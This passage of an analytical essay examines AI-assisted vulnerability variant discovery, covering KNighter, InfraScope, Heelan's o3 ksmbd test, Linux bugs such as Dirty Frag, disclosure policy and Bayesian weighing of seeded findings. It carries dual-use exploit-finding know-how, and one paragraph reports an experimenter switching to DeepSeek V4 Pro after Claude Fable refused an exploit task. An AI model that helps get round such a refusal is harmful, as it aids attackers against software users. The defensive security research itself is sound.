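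The KNighter paper compares these results with those of Smatch, a kernel checker whose rules experts wrote by hand. Smatch gave 4,840 errors and warnings, but none identified a bug that KNighter had found. This shows that the patches contained knowledge missing from Smatch's rules. For example, those rules did not account for devm_kzalloc returning a null pointer. The comparison did not measure how many of Smatch's real findings KNighter would miss.

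Like the SQLite finding, some of KNighter's discoveries are only loosely related to their seeds. In one patch, developers stopped a driver from copying too much user text into a 64-byte buffer and left room for the zero that marks the end of the text. The checker built from this patch led to a different mistake in a network simulation driver, which limited the length of user text in a fixed-size buffer but never added the zero.

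### InfraScope: a description instead of a pattern

A checker for devm_kzalloc is useless in a program that has no such function. GRAPE's patterns have the same limitation, since they consist of names and fragments from the original code. Dong and colleagues wanted to search programs that different teams had written independently, so InfraScope describes the seed bug by what happens in it. Language-model agents then carry out the search as follows:

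1. **Describing the seed bug.** An agent reads a known attack's path through the code. It records the condition that triggers the bug, how the attacker's data travels, which safeguard is missing and whom the program wrongly trusts. It also lists the modules, or functional parts of the program, that the path crosses.
2. **Mapping the target.** The agent assigns each file in the target to roles from a fixed list, such as loading models or providing a web interface. CodeQL supplies the function calls that connect the modules.
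3. **Choosing where to look.** InfraScope ranks programs by their similarity to the seed bug's program in purpose, intended users, modules and dependencies. Within each program, it gives first priority to modules that resemble the affected ones, second priority to modules that directly call them or that they call, and third to everything else.
4. **Inspecting the code.** An agent reads files in that order, with tools for searching code and tracing data much like those in Naptime. Each program gets at most three rounds. Because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, InfraScope keeps a separate record of files already read, suspicions raised and ideas rejected, and gives it to the agent in each new round.
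5. **Confirming the result.** Another agent checks each suspicion against the code. If the flaw looks exploitable and the program is safe to set up, the agent builds a small demonstration and runs it in an isolated container.

The record of rejected ideas is useful because an agent whose notes contained only its conclusions might reopen files it had already cleared or pursue the same wrong theory twice.

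A search that started from unsafe adapter loading in LLaMA-Factory found the same flaw in ms-swift. For this kind of search, the description of the original flaw has to include who controls the adapter's location, what loads the file and which safeguard is missing. The names and number of intermediate functions are irrelevant. ms-swift was a promising target because it does a similar job to LLaMA-Factory. Dong and colleagues compared eight programs and found that the average pair shared 35% of their combined module roles, while LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift shared 65%.

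Because ms-swift loads the adapter through a separate command, a searcher has to realize that the user still controls the adapter's location after it passes through that command. An analyst could add this connection to a CodeQL query only if they already knew about it. A language model can find the connection by reading the code that builds the command and the code that receives it.

### How InfraScope compared with other tools

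Dong and colleagues tested InfraScope with eight seed bugs and 20 target programs. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Vulnhalla, which runs CodeQL queries and has a language model filter the results. They gave Claude Code each seed bug's type, its path through the original program and a set of inspection tools. For Vulnhalla, they wrote queries for the general family of each seed bug. All three tools ran on the DeepSeek-V3.2 model, so the result for Claude Code doesn't show how well Anthropic's own models would do.

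The researchers pooled the suspected flaws, judged each by hand and counted 69 as real. Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, give a rough measure of cost:

| | Claude Code | Vulnhalla | InfraScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported | 25 | 10 | 24 |
| False reports | 39 | 16 | 7 |
| Precision | 39% | 38% | 77% |
| Share of the 69 known flaws found | 36% | 14% | 35% |
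| Tokens used | 384 million | 15 million | 52 million |
| Tokens per real flaw | 15.4 million | 1.5 million | 2.2 million |

InfraScope found almost as many real flaws as Claude Code, with less than a fifth of the false reports and about a seventh of the tokens. Vulnhalla used the fewest tokens per real flaw but found fewer than half as many.

The experiment doesn't show which part of InfraScope accounts for its precision. InfraScope's last step checks suspected vulnerabilities and discards those that fail, while the researchers describe prompting Claude Code only to search for similar vulnerabilities. Dong and colleagues don't report running InfraScope without that step or adding it to Claude Code, either of which would have separated the effect of better searching from that of better checking.

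The reported accuracy scores are 60% for InfraScope, 43% for Vulnhalla and 37% for Claude Code. These scores are misleading because a tool is counted as correct whenever it doesn't make a false report that another tool made. The pool contained 62 false reports, so a tool that reported nothing would score 62 out of 131, or 47%, which is higher than Vulnhalla or Claude Code.

Every tool missed most of the 69 known flaws, and probably others that nobody has found. The three tools made only 59 correct reports in total, so at least ten of the 69 flaws must have been found another way. Longer runs of InfraScope, which uncovered more flaws, may have found some of them.

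InfraScope missed some flaws because it first searched modules that resembled those in the seed bug. GPT-SoVITS, which accounts for the most misses, is a speech synthesis program with many separate screens and audio tools, several of which pass a user's text or file paths into operating system commands. InfraScope used up its three rounds before it opened the relevant files. When the researchers raised the limit, it reported these flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost. It could recognize the flaws, but it had ranked the files too low to reach them in three rounds.

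Errors in the map of modules can have the same effect. InfraScope missed some unsafe loading code that was spread over modules it hadn't marked as relevant. On average across the 20 programs, only 52% of its roles exactly matched the ones people assigned. Dong and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to programs whose modules have no clear boundaries, but a file with a debatable role can still end up in the wrong place in the queue.

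One argument is that the other tools had more freedom because their instructions were looser. But freedom alone doesn't seem to prevent missed flaws, since Claude Code missed 44 of the known ones despite having looser guidance and seven times as many tokens.

The researchers recorded whether each suspected flaw was real, but not whether it was a variant of a seed bug. Some of the flaws InfraScope missed may therefore be unrelated vulnerabilities that a search for variants would not be expected to find. Some of the 24 real flaws InfraScope found also resembled more than one seed bug, so the researchers made 32 attributions in total.

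Every tool had some information from the seed bugs, since even Vulnhalla's queries reflected the families those bugs belong to. The experiment therefore compares ways of using a seed but doesn't measure how much having one helps. An agent that knew nothing about LLaMA-Factory might also have found the flaw in ms-swift.

### Why running the code does not settle every case

All seven of InfraScope's false reports passed its final check. In several, the demonstration worked but the program was doing what its designers intended. For example, the simulation program IsaacSim includes a notebook that runs whatever code its user types. The agent reported this as a vulnerability, although the user normally has permission to run code there. In other reports, the agent assumed that an attacker could supply files that only the program's operator controls.

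AddressSanitizer clearly identifies memory errors because a write outside allocated memory is wrong no matter who caused it. The flaws in this study depend on who is allowed to do what, so running the code can't confirm them unless someone also knows the program's security policy.

Dong and colleagues used InfraScope to search for variants within a single program, the AI agent framework OpenClaw. The seed was a flaw in the list of commands that the agent may run. OpenClaw checked a command as plain text, but the operating system interpreted it differently and could run something the list didn't allow. InfraScope found three more flaws. One was another way around the same list, another involved outdated or incomplete checks of names and roles in a voice chat feature, and the third let untrusted web pages give instructions to the Android app.

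These flaws have in common at most the very general rule that a check must cover what the program will actually do. Only the new route around the command list clearly fits Zheng and colleagues' definition of a variant. InfraScope also needed human help to find the flaw in the Android app. Its agent had drifted into irrelevant modules because the fixed list of roles didn't suit OpenClaw, and the researchers corrected the assignment by hand.

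### Transfer between programs that share no code

In KNighter, a language model replaces the expert who writes a checker, but the checker still looks for particular functions and operations. In InfraScope, a model also assesses the target code, so the rule can remain a description of behaviour. The same rule can then be used to search programs that do the same thing in different ways.

The same mistakes do appear in different programs of this kind. Dong and colleagues collected 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in software for building and running AI systems, 232 of them with enough detail to compare. Eleven, across seven projects, let an attacker choose a web address for the program to fetch. Nine, across five projects, involved unsafe loading of models. Mistakes also recur within a single project. LlamaIndex, a tool for connecting language models to data, has separate code for each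 database it supports. In two of these modules, which use different functions, the programmers put a document's identifier directly into a database command, which lets an attacker alter the command.

InfraScope's best seed was the flaw in LLaMA-Factory, which the researchers linked to 12 findings in three other programs. That is probably more than a typical seed bug would lead to, because the researchers chose seed bugs from programs with similar counterparts, in a field where many teams build the same features. They also measured how much the programs' functions overlapped but not how much code the programs had copied from one another, so an older method might also have found some of the 12.

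A more general description also makes the seed less distinctive. A text signature from parser A contains information that a searcher could get only from that code. Without names and functions, the rule from LLaMA-Factory is that a program should not load an untrusted file in a way that can run code hidden inside it. Security researchers knew this long before anyone reported the flaw in LLaMA-Factory, and a language model has probably read it many times. So the seed may have given InfraScope little more than a known kind of mistake to look for and the part of the program to search.

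## How small a clue can be

InfraScope started from a detailed account of a known attack. Other searchers start with less, such as a short advisory or a rumour. Seeded search and open-ended discovery are therefore two ends of a scale, and many real searches fall between them.

### A scale of clues

| Clue | In the image viewer | What the searcher still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with a test case | The commit for parser A and a file that crashes the old version | Which other code breaks the same rule, and how to adapt the file |
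| Bare commit | The commit without the file | The above, plus what the mistake was and which input reaches it |
| Advisory text | A notice that a malicious image in format A can overrun memory | The above, plus which code is responsible |
| The right function | The caption code of parser D, without comment | What is wrong with it, if anything |
| Rumour | Word that somebody has found a memory error in the viewer | Where the error is and what causes it |
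| General knowledge | Parsers often trust lengths stated in a file | Everything specific to this program |

The order is approximate because the clues differ in kind. A patch, a commit or an advisory describes a known bug, so it leads to a variant only by analogy. A pointer to parser D's caption code reveals where the new bug is, which may help more than the whole patch for parser A.

PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, suggests that developers ask how much intelligence a patch reveals. For location, one can answer by counting how many times a clue halves the amount of code to read:

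narrowing in bits = log₂(functions to read before the clue / functions to read after it)

Being told that the error is in parser D's caption function narrows a search of the viewer's 20,000 functions by 14.3 bits. The commit for parser A narrows it almost as much, by 12.3 bits, if each of the four parsers left to check has one caption function. A rumour that the error is somewhere in 500 functions of image-reading code narrows it by 5.3 bits. These figures cover only location, and leave out anything else a clue can supply, such as the broken rule or a triggering input.

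### Patches and advisories

Big Sleep's SQLite seed commit is at the top of the scale because it came with a test, which the agent tried to reuse. Xiao and colleagues' Firefox task is one level lower because the models received the diff without the test. All six models had the same clue, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18 patches, Claude Opus 4.8 on 11, and Claude Opus 4.5 on only 2, so how small a clue can be depends on the model.

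How small a clue can be also depends on the bug. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 trials on each patch, Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 for seven patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. A bare commit gives a strong model nearly everything it needs to trigger some bugs, but others still take luck or many attempts.

A second experiment tested the models on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel without source code. They received the compiled program from before and after each fix, a function-by-function comparison of the two versions, and Microsoft's advisory, which named the class of bug. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws for about $2,200 in total. This doesn't show how much the advisory helped, because the models also had the comparison. CyberGym's main task comes closer to testing advisory text, since its agents work from the code and a written description of the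 bug.

These experiments all measure how well a model can reproduce a known bug, not how well it can find a variant.

Developers can try to hide a security fix by surrounding it with unrelated changes. PentesterLab argues that this no longer gives much protection, because language models can process long diffs that would tire a human reader. A clean, minimal patch is easier for colleagues to review, but it also gives an attacker a precise description of the flaw.

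### From Copy Fail to Dirty Frag

In the spring of 2026, a public Linux bug called Copy Fail led to others within weeks. It let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Less than two weeks after Copy Fail was disclosed, SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, reported that a second flaw, Dirty Frag, let users do the same on most major versions of Linux.

Hyunwoo Kim, who discovered Dirty Frag, writes in *Dirty Frag* that Copy Fail "was the motivation for starting this research". Dirty Frag combines two bugs. One had been in the kernel's code for encrypted network traffic since January 2017 and had the same sink, or final dangerous operation, as Copy Fail. The other was in the code for a different network protocol. Administrators who had protected their machines from Copy Fail by switching off the module it used were still exposed, because Dirty Frag doesn't need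 that module.

Dirty Frag reaches a shared sink by a new route, much like the callee-chain variants in Chromium. But Kim doesn't mention using an AI tool, so Dirty Frag is evidence of how much a public bug can help a skilled person, not of what AI systems can do.

William Bowling, working with a team called V12, found another bug in the series, Fragnesia, and James (2026) relayed the disclosure in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*. Fragnesia is a separate bug in the same encryption code and needed its own patch, although the temporary protection against Dirty Frag also blocks it.

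Kim had reported Dirty Frag under an embargo, an agreement among the people who know about a flaw to keep quiet while developers prepare a fix. Nine hours after Kim reported the bug in the encryption code, Kuan-Ting Chen reported it independently. Someone else then noticed the commit that fixed it, which was already public but not labelled as a security matter. That person worked out the flaw from that commit alone and disclosed it before any Linux distribution had a patch ready.

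### Heelan's test of o3

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan describes a search that starts with the right code but no seed bug. In 2025 he was examining ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had found a use-after-free bug by hand in its code for logins through the Kerberos authentication system, and wanted to know whether OpenAI's o3 model would find it too.

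Heelan didn't tell the model about the bug, but he did tell it to look for use-after-free bugs. He also explained how ksmbd works and what an attacker could control, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. The model had no tools, so it couldn't run anything. It received the login code, the functions that this code calls up to three levels deep, and the code that manages connections. Heelan chose three levels because that was enough to include everything relevant to the bug, so his knowledge of the answer influenced which code he included.

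In a second test he gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands.

| | Login code | All commands |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,300 | 12,000 |
| Tokens per run | 27,000 | 100,000 |
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that found the known bug | 8 | 1 |
| Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it | 36 | About 300 |
| Tokens of code in that many runs | 1 million | 30 million |

The last two rows follow from the hit rates. If each run finds the bug with probability p, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% after 36 runs at p = 8% and about 300 at p = 1%. By this estimate, leaving out three quarters of the code cut the cost of finding the bug by a factor of 30. This factor is very rough because a single hit in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The length of the input may also explain some of the difference, since models often reason worse about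 long texts.

Given only the login code, o3 concluded in 66 runs that there was no bug, and it made 28 false reports. With the eight correct reports, that adds up to 102, more than the number of runs, presumably because some runs produced more than one report. Even though o3 was given the right code and told which class of bug to look for, only 22% of its reports were correct.

The second test also produced a report of a bug that Heelan hadn't known about. Two connections can share one ksmbd session. If one of them logs off, ksmbd frees the user's record while the other connection may still be using it. The login bug also involves freeing this record too early, so most definitions would count the new bug as a variant of it.

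But o3 didn't find it by studying a known bug. The login bug was in the 12,000 lines, but nothing marked it as a mistake. Under the Chromium survey's rule, which considers how the finder came upon a bug, the one o3 found would be distinct. o3 did have a class of bug to look for and a small part of the kernel where an expert had already found problems. Heelan puts the ratio of real to false reports in this test at about 1 to 50.

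The new bug also showed Heelan that his fix for the login bug was inadequate. He had proposed clearing the pointer to the user's record after freeing the record. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record between the two steps. When Heelan went back to o3's earlier reports on the login bug, he found that some described this problem and others contained the same mistake as his fix. He admits that, with so many false reports, he might not have read them carefully enough to notice.

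### Finding a bug from a rumour

Anil Madhavapeddy, a professor at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, reported in August 2026 that a rumour can be enough to find a vulnerability. His example was a path traversal bug in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software. Such a bug can let an attacker get files from outside the one folder a server is supposed to share. CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, gives 11 August as the date of the private report, 14 August for the public proposal of a fix and 20 August for the release.

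According to Willison (2026), Madhavapeddy's website received requests probing for this kind of flaw about ten minutes after the fix became public. He took them as a sign that automated systems were watching public repositories. If so, those systems had the fix itself to work from, which gives far more information than a rumour. The timing could also be a coincidence, because automated scanners routinely send such requests to websites.

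In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes an experimenter who started from a rumour and said his agents found the exploit "*just by knowing roughly what it was about*". Claude Fable refused the task, so the experimenter switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that this model wrote an exploit in under a minute from a vague description.

Madhavapeddy already knew the answer when he described the bug to his agents, so even a vague description from him may have contained more than a real rumour would. Knowing only that cohttp has a path traversal bug also makes the search fairly easy, because such bugs occur where a program turns a web request into a file name, and the function at fault is called resolve_local_file. He would have had to run the same agents on cohttp without the rumour to measure how much it helped.

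A searcher also learns from a rumour that there is something to find. In most of its runs on the login code, o3 concluded that there was no bug. A searcher can't tell from that conclusion alone whether it is right, but one who has heard of a bug can disregard it and try again.

Big Sleep's discovery of CVE-2025-6965, the SQLite flaw previously known only to attackers, also belongs near this level because the clue came from threat intelligence. Evidence that attackers know of a flaw in a particular program confirms that the flaw exists, even if it reveals nothing about the code responsible.

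### What maintainers should publish

If small clues are enough, maintainers have to consider how much they write in public about the bugs they fix. Shephard (2026) raised this question in *Public security analysis and LLM-assisted variant discovery*, posted on 11 May to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. He had found real vulnerabilities by using language models to go through bug records, code reviews, commit messages and advisories. He argued that detailed reasoning about how someone could exploit a bug, or about sensitive code nearby, stays useful to attackers after the fix. He suggested publishing a bug's impact and its fix but keeping deeper analysis in restricted channels. He gave no figures or examples.

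The list's archive shows no replies to that message, but a related argument had been running in another thread since April. Obenour (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes an exchange between two other participants. Jeremy Stanley was tempted to treat any vulnerability found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and to give up on embargoes for such reports. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed that anyone who asks a model a similar question should expect a similar result.

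ROI AI, which posted from the same mail domain as Shephard, argued the opposite in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. It said that private reports let maintainers work at their own pace, while public ones pressure them and help attackers. It also claimed that AI agents could easily filter the growing number of reports. Someone in the thread objected that maintainers would then have to trust systems known to be imprecise, and recalled that curl had ended its bug bounty because of worthless AI-generated submissions.

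The file-copying program rclone has had a different experience from curl's. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, as saying that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Craig-Wood estimates that 75% of them contained something that needed attention.

Bachmeyer's assumption is too strong if it refers to asking a model only once. In Heelan's first test, the same model found the known bug in only eight of 100 attempts at the same question, so a second person who asked once would probably have missed it. But attackers can also ask 100 times, and two people can find the same flaw at almost the same time, as Chen and Kim did when they reported one nine hours apart.

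Shephard's proposal to keep the analysis private would help only if the analysis gives attackers useful information that the fix doesn't. In BugStone's experiments, the most accurate model gained the least when an explicit rule replaced the seed patch, and Mythos Preview reproduced most of the Firefox bugs without any advisory. Keeping the analysis private would therefore hinder attackers with weak models more than those with strong ones, and the benefit should shrink as models improve. It would also hurt defenders, since developers of similar programs could no longer use the analysis to look for the same mistake in their own code.

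### Known patterns in unknown places

A model with no patch, advisory or rumour to work from still has what it learned in training. CSET argues that this helps a lot, because new bugs mostly follow old patterns, models are good at generalizing from patterns they have seen, and there are plenty of well-documented vulnerabilities for them to learn from. Even if language models lack creativity and mostly reflect their training data, as critics say, CSET argues that this can be a strength in security work. On this view, what a model learned in training serves as a kind of seed for every search it makes.

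In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. They gave the model the current code and ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions on how to use them. On OpenSC, a program for smart cards, the model tried fuzzing and then manual analysis without success. It then searched for calls to functions that programmers often misuse. It found a place with several consecutive calls to strcat, which joins pieces of text without checking whether the result fits, and recognized that the combined text could overrun the available memory.

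Programmers have known for decades that strcat is dangerous, and a text search can list every call to it within seconds. But a call is safe if the programmer has made sure that the destination buffer has enough room, so the model had to work out whether there was enough room here. Fuzzers had rarely run this line because an input has to meet many conditions to reach it.

CSET says that pattern matching alone can't automate the work, which also requires building programs, running tools such as fuzzers and interpreting their output. It adds that some flaws are hard to find automatically because they depend on complex business rules or on many state changes across several components.

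Another of Anthropic's examples shows how broadly the word "pattern" can be applied. CGIF, a library for GIF images, assumed that compressed data would always be smaller than the original. This is nearly always true, but the compression method that GIF files use can occasionally make data larger, and the result overruns the memory set aside for it. The bug is a buffer overflow, one of the oldest classes of bug. The model had to understand the compression method to trigger it, and Carlini and colleagues point out that a fuzzer could run every line and branch of the library and still miss it. CSET's claim holds for classes of bug, but bugs in the same class can differ enormously in how hard they are to find.

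Models can use familiar patterns to find flaws that maintainers have overlooked for years. The maintainers of http4k, a toolkit for web services, had Claude review their code in several rounds. http4k's *Tale of the tape* reports that the toolkit's XML parser used default settings known to cause vulnerabilities in other projects, and that an earlier security fix had missed one type of attack. The maintainers considered none of the findings exotic. The fourth round found problems that the first three had missed, so even a model that knows a pattern may need several passes to find where it occurs.

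### Agents that choose their own seeds

An agent that receives no clue may be able to find one. In another case that Carlini and colleagues describe, Claude looked for vulnerabilities in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files. It again tried fuzzing and manual analysis, and neither produced anything significant. It then read the project's commit history and found a security-relevant commit. It worked out what the change did, checked the other places that called the same function, and found one that was still unprotected. It confirmed the flaw by building a file that crashed the program. The Hacker News (2026) describes the flaw as a missing bounds check, which is also the flaw in parser D.

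This was a seeded search, even though nobody had supplied the seed or asked for variant analysis. In Zheng and colleagues' terms, the result looks like a same-callee variant. The model succeeded only after using a hint in the repository. Its instructions contained no hint, so Anthropic could truthfully say that the model had been given none.

The run allows a rough comparison, because the same model had failed on Ghostscript before it turned to the program's history. This is weak evidence, since the model had learned more about Ghostscript by the time it changed its approach, and another run might have gone differently.

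Choosing a seed is a separate skill. In Big Sleep's 2024 search, people filtered the commits before the agent saw them. On Ghostscript, the model had to decide which past changes mattered for security. The person who exposed Dirty Frag made the same kind of judgment about a single unlabelled fix. Attackers can use any open-source project's history this way, so the skill matters in practice, whatever it implies about searching without a seed.

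Commit history is only one source of seeds. A project's files may also contain lists of past changes, tests that developers added after earlier bugs, and comments that warn of old mistakes. A model may also look for bugs similar to a published vulnerability in its training data, in which case the files it opened would not show where the idea came from.

Even choosing the target can give an AI system a small clue. The company AISLE built a system that searched OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for vulnerabilities. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) says that humans choose the system's targets but don't take part in discovering the vulnerabilities. The name of a large library reveals little about where its bugs are. Heelan's choice of ksmbd was more informative, because he had already found bugs there.

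It is unclear how often models choose their own seeds. Carlini and colleagues describe three of their more than 500 findings in detail, and only the one in Ghostscript began with a past fix. But their list of the ways the model works starts with looking at past fixes, which suggests that Ghostscript was not an isolated case. To count the others, someone would have to check the record of each run for the commits the model read before it found the bug.

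## Whether variant findings are evidence of open-ended discovery

Claude started on Ghostscript without a seed and found a flaw only after choosing its own seed from the project's history. That run makes it hard to separate variant analysis from open-ended discovery. One could argue that success with a seed proves little about searching without one, or that all good vulnerability research starts from a seed, so using one shouldn't count against the model. The premises of both arguments can be checked against the evidence.

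### The case against

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Open-ended discovery takes five steps: choosing where to look, forming a theory of what is wrong there, getting the program to run that code, triggering the flaw, and recognizing the result as a flaw.
2. A seed supplies much of the first two.
3. Success with a seed therefore shows only that the searcher can do the other three.

The first premise fits a careful human auditor, but not every search needs all five steps. A fuzzer works without a theory about the code, and Big Sleep's agent had only a vague one until SQLite halted. A searcher with enough money can also avoid most of the work of choosing where to look. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic did this. The model first rated each file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to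 contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that parses data from the internet might get a 5. The researchers then started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest ratings. A bad rating in such a search raises the cost but doesn't necessarily stop an agent from finding the bug.

Whether the first premise holds therefore depends partly on price. Suppose a model completes the last three steps in 30% of runs when it is looking at the right code and suspects the right flaw, but a run without a seed gets that far only once in 500. Without a seed, the model then succeeds in about one run in 1,700. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, so $20 a run is a reasonable assumption. Each find would cost about $33,000 without a seed and about $67 with a seed that supplied both the code and the suspicion. A hobbyist who couldn't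 afford $33,000 would say that the model can't discover anything unaided, but a government might consider that price cheap.

The second premise holds when the seed is good. The commit for parser A narrows the search from 20,000 functions to four and shows which rule to check. BugStone's prompt comparison is somewhat unfair to models given no clue, but it is direct evidence that a model can do well with a rule from a seed and badly without one.

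A poor seed gives the agent less help. In the SQLite run, the June commit led the agent to the right part of the query planner but gave it no correct theory of the bug, because the bug broke a different rule from the one the commit addressed.

The conclusion makes the remaining three steps sound minor, but they may be most of the work in well-tested software. One example is the bug that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver can acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, and OpenBSD's kernel keeps a list of the gaps between them. The code checked whether the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but didn't check the start. The missing check was usually harmless by itself. But if one acknowledgement removed the only gap in the list and also called for a new one, the code tried to write to a null address and crashed the machine.

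That combination looked impossible because the start of the range would have to be both at or below the start of the gap and above every byte acknowledged so far. But OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting them as signed 32-bit numbers, so if an attacker chose a start about two billion away from the real positions, the subtraction overflowed and both comparisons came out true.

A seed that revealed the missing check would have left the searcher with what looked like a harmless mistake. The searcher would still have had to notice the second mistake and find a number that met two seemingly contradictory conditions. A seeded success can therefore show a great deal about the searcher's ability to do the last three steps, but it doesn't show that the searcher could have done the first two, so the sceptical argument still holds for those.

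### The case for

Skilled researchers and attackers also start from earlier bugs. Carlini and colleagues add that most humans who find and exploit vulnerabilities "reuse known vulnerability classes too". By this argument, starting from an old bug is no more reason to doubt a model's skill than a human researcher's.

Knowing a class of bug helps much less than knowing a recent bug in the program being searched. People also trust a human researcher because of that person's other work, and because they expect someone with one skill to have related ones. Models' skills are more uneven, as Llama-4's scores in the BugStone tests show. Claude Opus 4.6 was also uneven, as it was good at finding bugs in Firefox but very poor at exploiting them.

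Another argument is that seeds are plentiful, so a model that needs one will rarely lack one. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 423 security bugs fixed in Firefox releases in April 2026, and every fix is a possible seed. This is a good reason to take variant finding seriously, but it doesn't show that a model could find vulnerabilities without a seed. Some programs also have few useful seeds, either because they are new or because their maintainers have already followed up each old bug. In Mozilla's data from 2007, nearly half of the components that needed security fixes had never needed one before.

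The strongest argument that variant findings are evidence of open-ended discovery comes from finds only loosely related to their seed, like the one in SQLite. If the seed doesn't contain the mistake, the agent has to work it out. An agent that could only match the pattern in a diff would not have found the bug in seriesBestIndex by starting from the June commit.

In that run, the agent identified the actual mistake only after the crash, which weakens this argument but does not refute it. Google Project Zero compares the full record of the run to the work of a human researcher who starts with one idea, considers others and ends up triggering a slightly different bug. The agent did real investigative work, but the run is better evidence of persistence and diagnosis than of an ability to predict a flaw from reading code.

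### What one success is worth

An invented example shows how to weigh the two arguments. Suppose 20 of 100 models can discover vulnerabilities unaided, so the starting estimate for any one model is 20%. Suppose also that these 20 find a variant 90% of the time when given a known vulnerability as a seed, and that the other 80 do so 50% of the time. Then 18 of the 20 succeed, along with 40 of the other 80. Of the 58 models that succeed, 18 (31%) can discover vulnerabilities unaided, compared with only 2 (about 5%) of the 42 that fail.

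The general formula is:

estimate after a success = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × c)

Here p is the starting estimate, a is the success rate of able models, and c is the success rate of the others. For a failure, 1 − a and 1 − c replace a and c.

In this example, finding a variant raises the odds that a model can find bugs without help by a factor of 1.8, while failing to find one lowers them by a factor of 5. Failure is the stronger evidence because a model that can find bugs without help should nearly always find the variant, but many models that can't will find it too.

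A failure is weak evidence of inability unless the model had a fair chance to succeed, which depends partly on its tools. Naptime's tools, for example, greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's buffer overflow tests. If a poor setup cut the success rate of able models from 90% to 60%, a failure would lower the estimated probability that the model is able only from 20% to about 17%.

The two sides disagree mainly about c. If the variant is almost a copy of the seed bug, even a model that can't discover anything unaided might find it 85% of the time, and a success would raise the estimate only from 20% to 21%. A loosely related variant is harder for every model to find, but probably more so for the less able ones. If the more able models succeed 30% of the time and the less able ones 10%, a success would raise the estimate to 43%. Someone who thinks luck explains such finds would set the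 two rates equal and leave the estimate at 20%.

These figures all assume a single attempt. Suppose instead that a team tries five seeds and announces any success. With the original rates, an able model would almost always produce at least one success, but so would a less able model, 97% of the time. The announcement therefore tells a reader almost nothing:

| What the reader learns | Estimate that the model can discover unaided |
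|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| It succeeded in its only attempt | 31% |
| It failed in its only attempt | 5% |
| It succeeded at least once in two attempts | 25% |
| It succeeded at least once in five attempts | 21% |
| It succeeded in exactly three of five attempts | 6% |
| It succeeded in exactly four of five attempts | 34% |
| It succeeded in all five attempts | 83% |

An able model should find more than three variants in five attempts, so that result would count against the model here, even though three sounds more impressive than one. Real attempts are less independent than they are in the table, because the same strengths and blind spots affect every run.

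Success rates in real programs can be far lower than 50%, as they were in Heelan's tests of o3. Suppose an able model succeeds in 2% of runs and a less able one in 0.5%, and a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model is the able one. A success in a single run would raise that estimate to 50%, but learning that at least one of 500 runs succeeded would raise it only to 21%. Google's announcement about SQLite reported one success but not the number of runs, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

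### Searches that began without a seed

Direct evidence of open-ended discovery has to come from searches that had no seed. Several AI systems had reported finds of this kind by September 2026. Before Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it worked with Mozilla to search Firefox using Opus 4.6, and Mozilla later ran its own search with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes finds by GPT-6 Astra, the first model that the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The table compares what each developer disclosed about these searches, with the 2024 SQLite search for reference:

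| Search | Instruction to the model | Bug or commit history supplied | What people chose | Runs and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep on SQLite, 2024 | Look for problems related to a given commit | One commit per run | The program and the set of commits | Not stated |
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox | Find new vulnerabilities in the current version; exact wording not stated | Not stated | The browser, starting with its JavaScript engine | Nearly 6,000 files scanned; cost not stated |
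| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Find a vulnerability in this program, focusing on one file | No bug supplied; access to history not stated | The program; the model ranked its files | About 1,000 runs for under $20,000 |
| Mythos Preview on FFmpeg | The same | The same | The same | Several hundred runs for about $10,000 |
| Mythos Preview on Firefox, by Mozilla | There is a bug in this part of the code; find it and build a test case | Not stated | Files and functions, using judgement and automated signals | Not stated |
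| Astra on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | Develop exploits for known vulnerabilities | 20 recently disclosed bugs | The bugs | Not stated |
| Astra on a browser and an operating system | Not stated | Not stated | The targets, in tests led by experts | Not stated |

Big Sleep's later finds belong in this record only where Google has explained how the search began. The 2025 SQLite flaw doesn't belong, because that search began with threat intelligence. Google Cloud lists Big Sleep among the tools it uses to find and fix vulnerabilities, but that description doesn't show which searches started from a commit.

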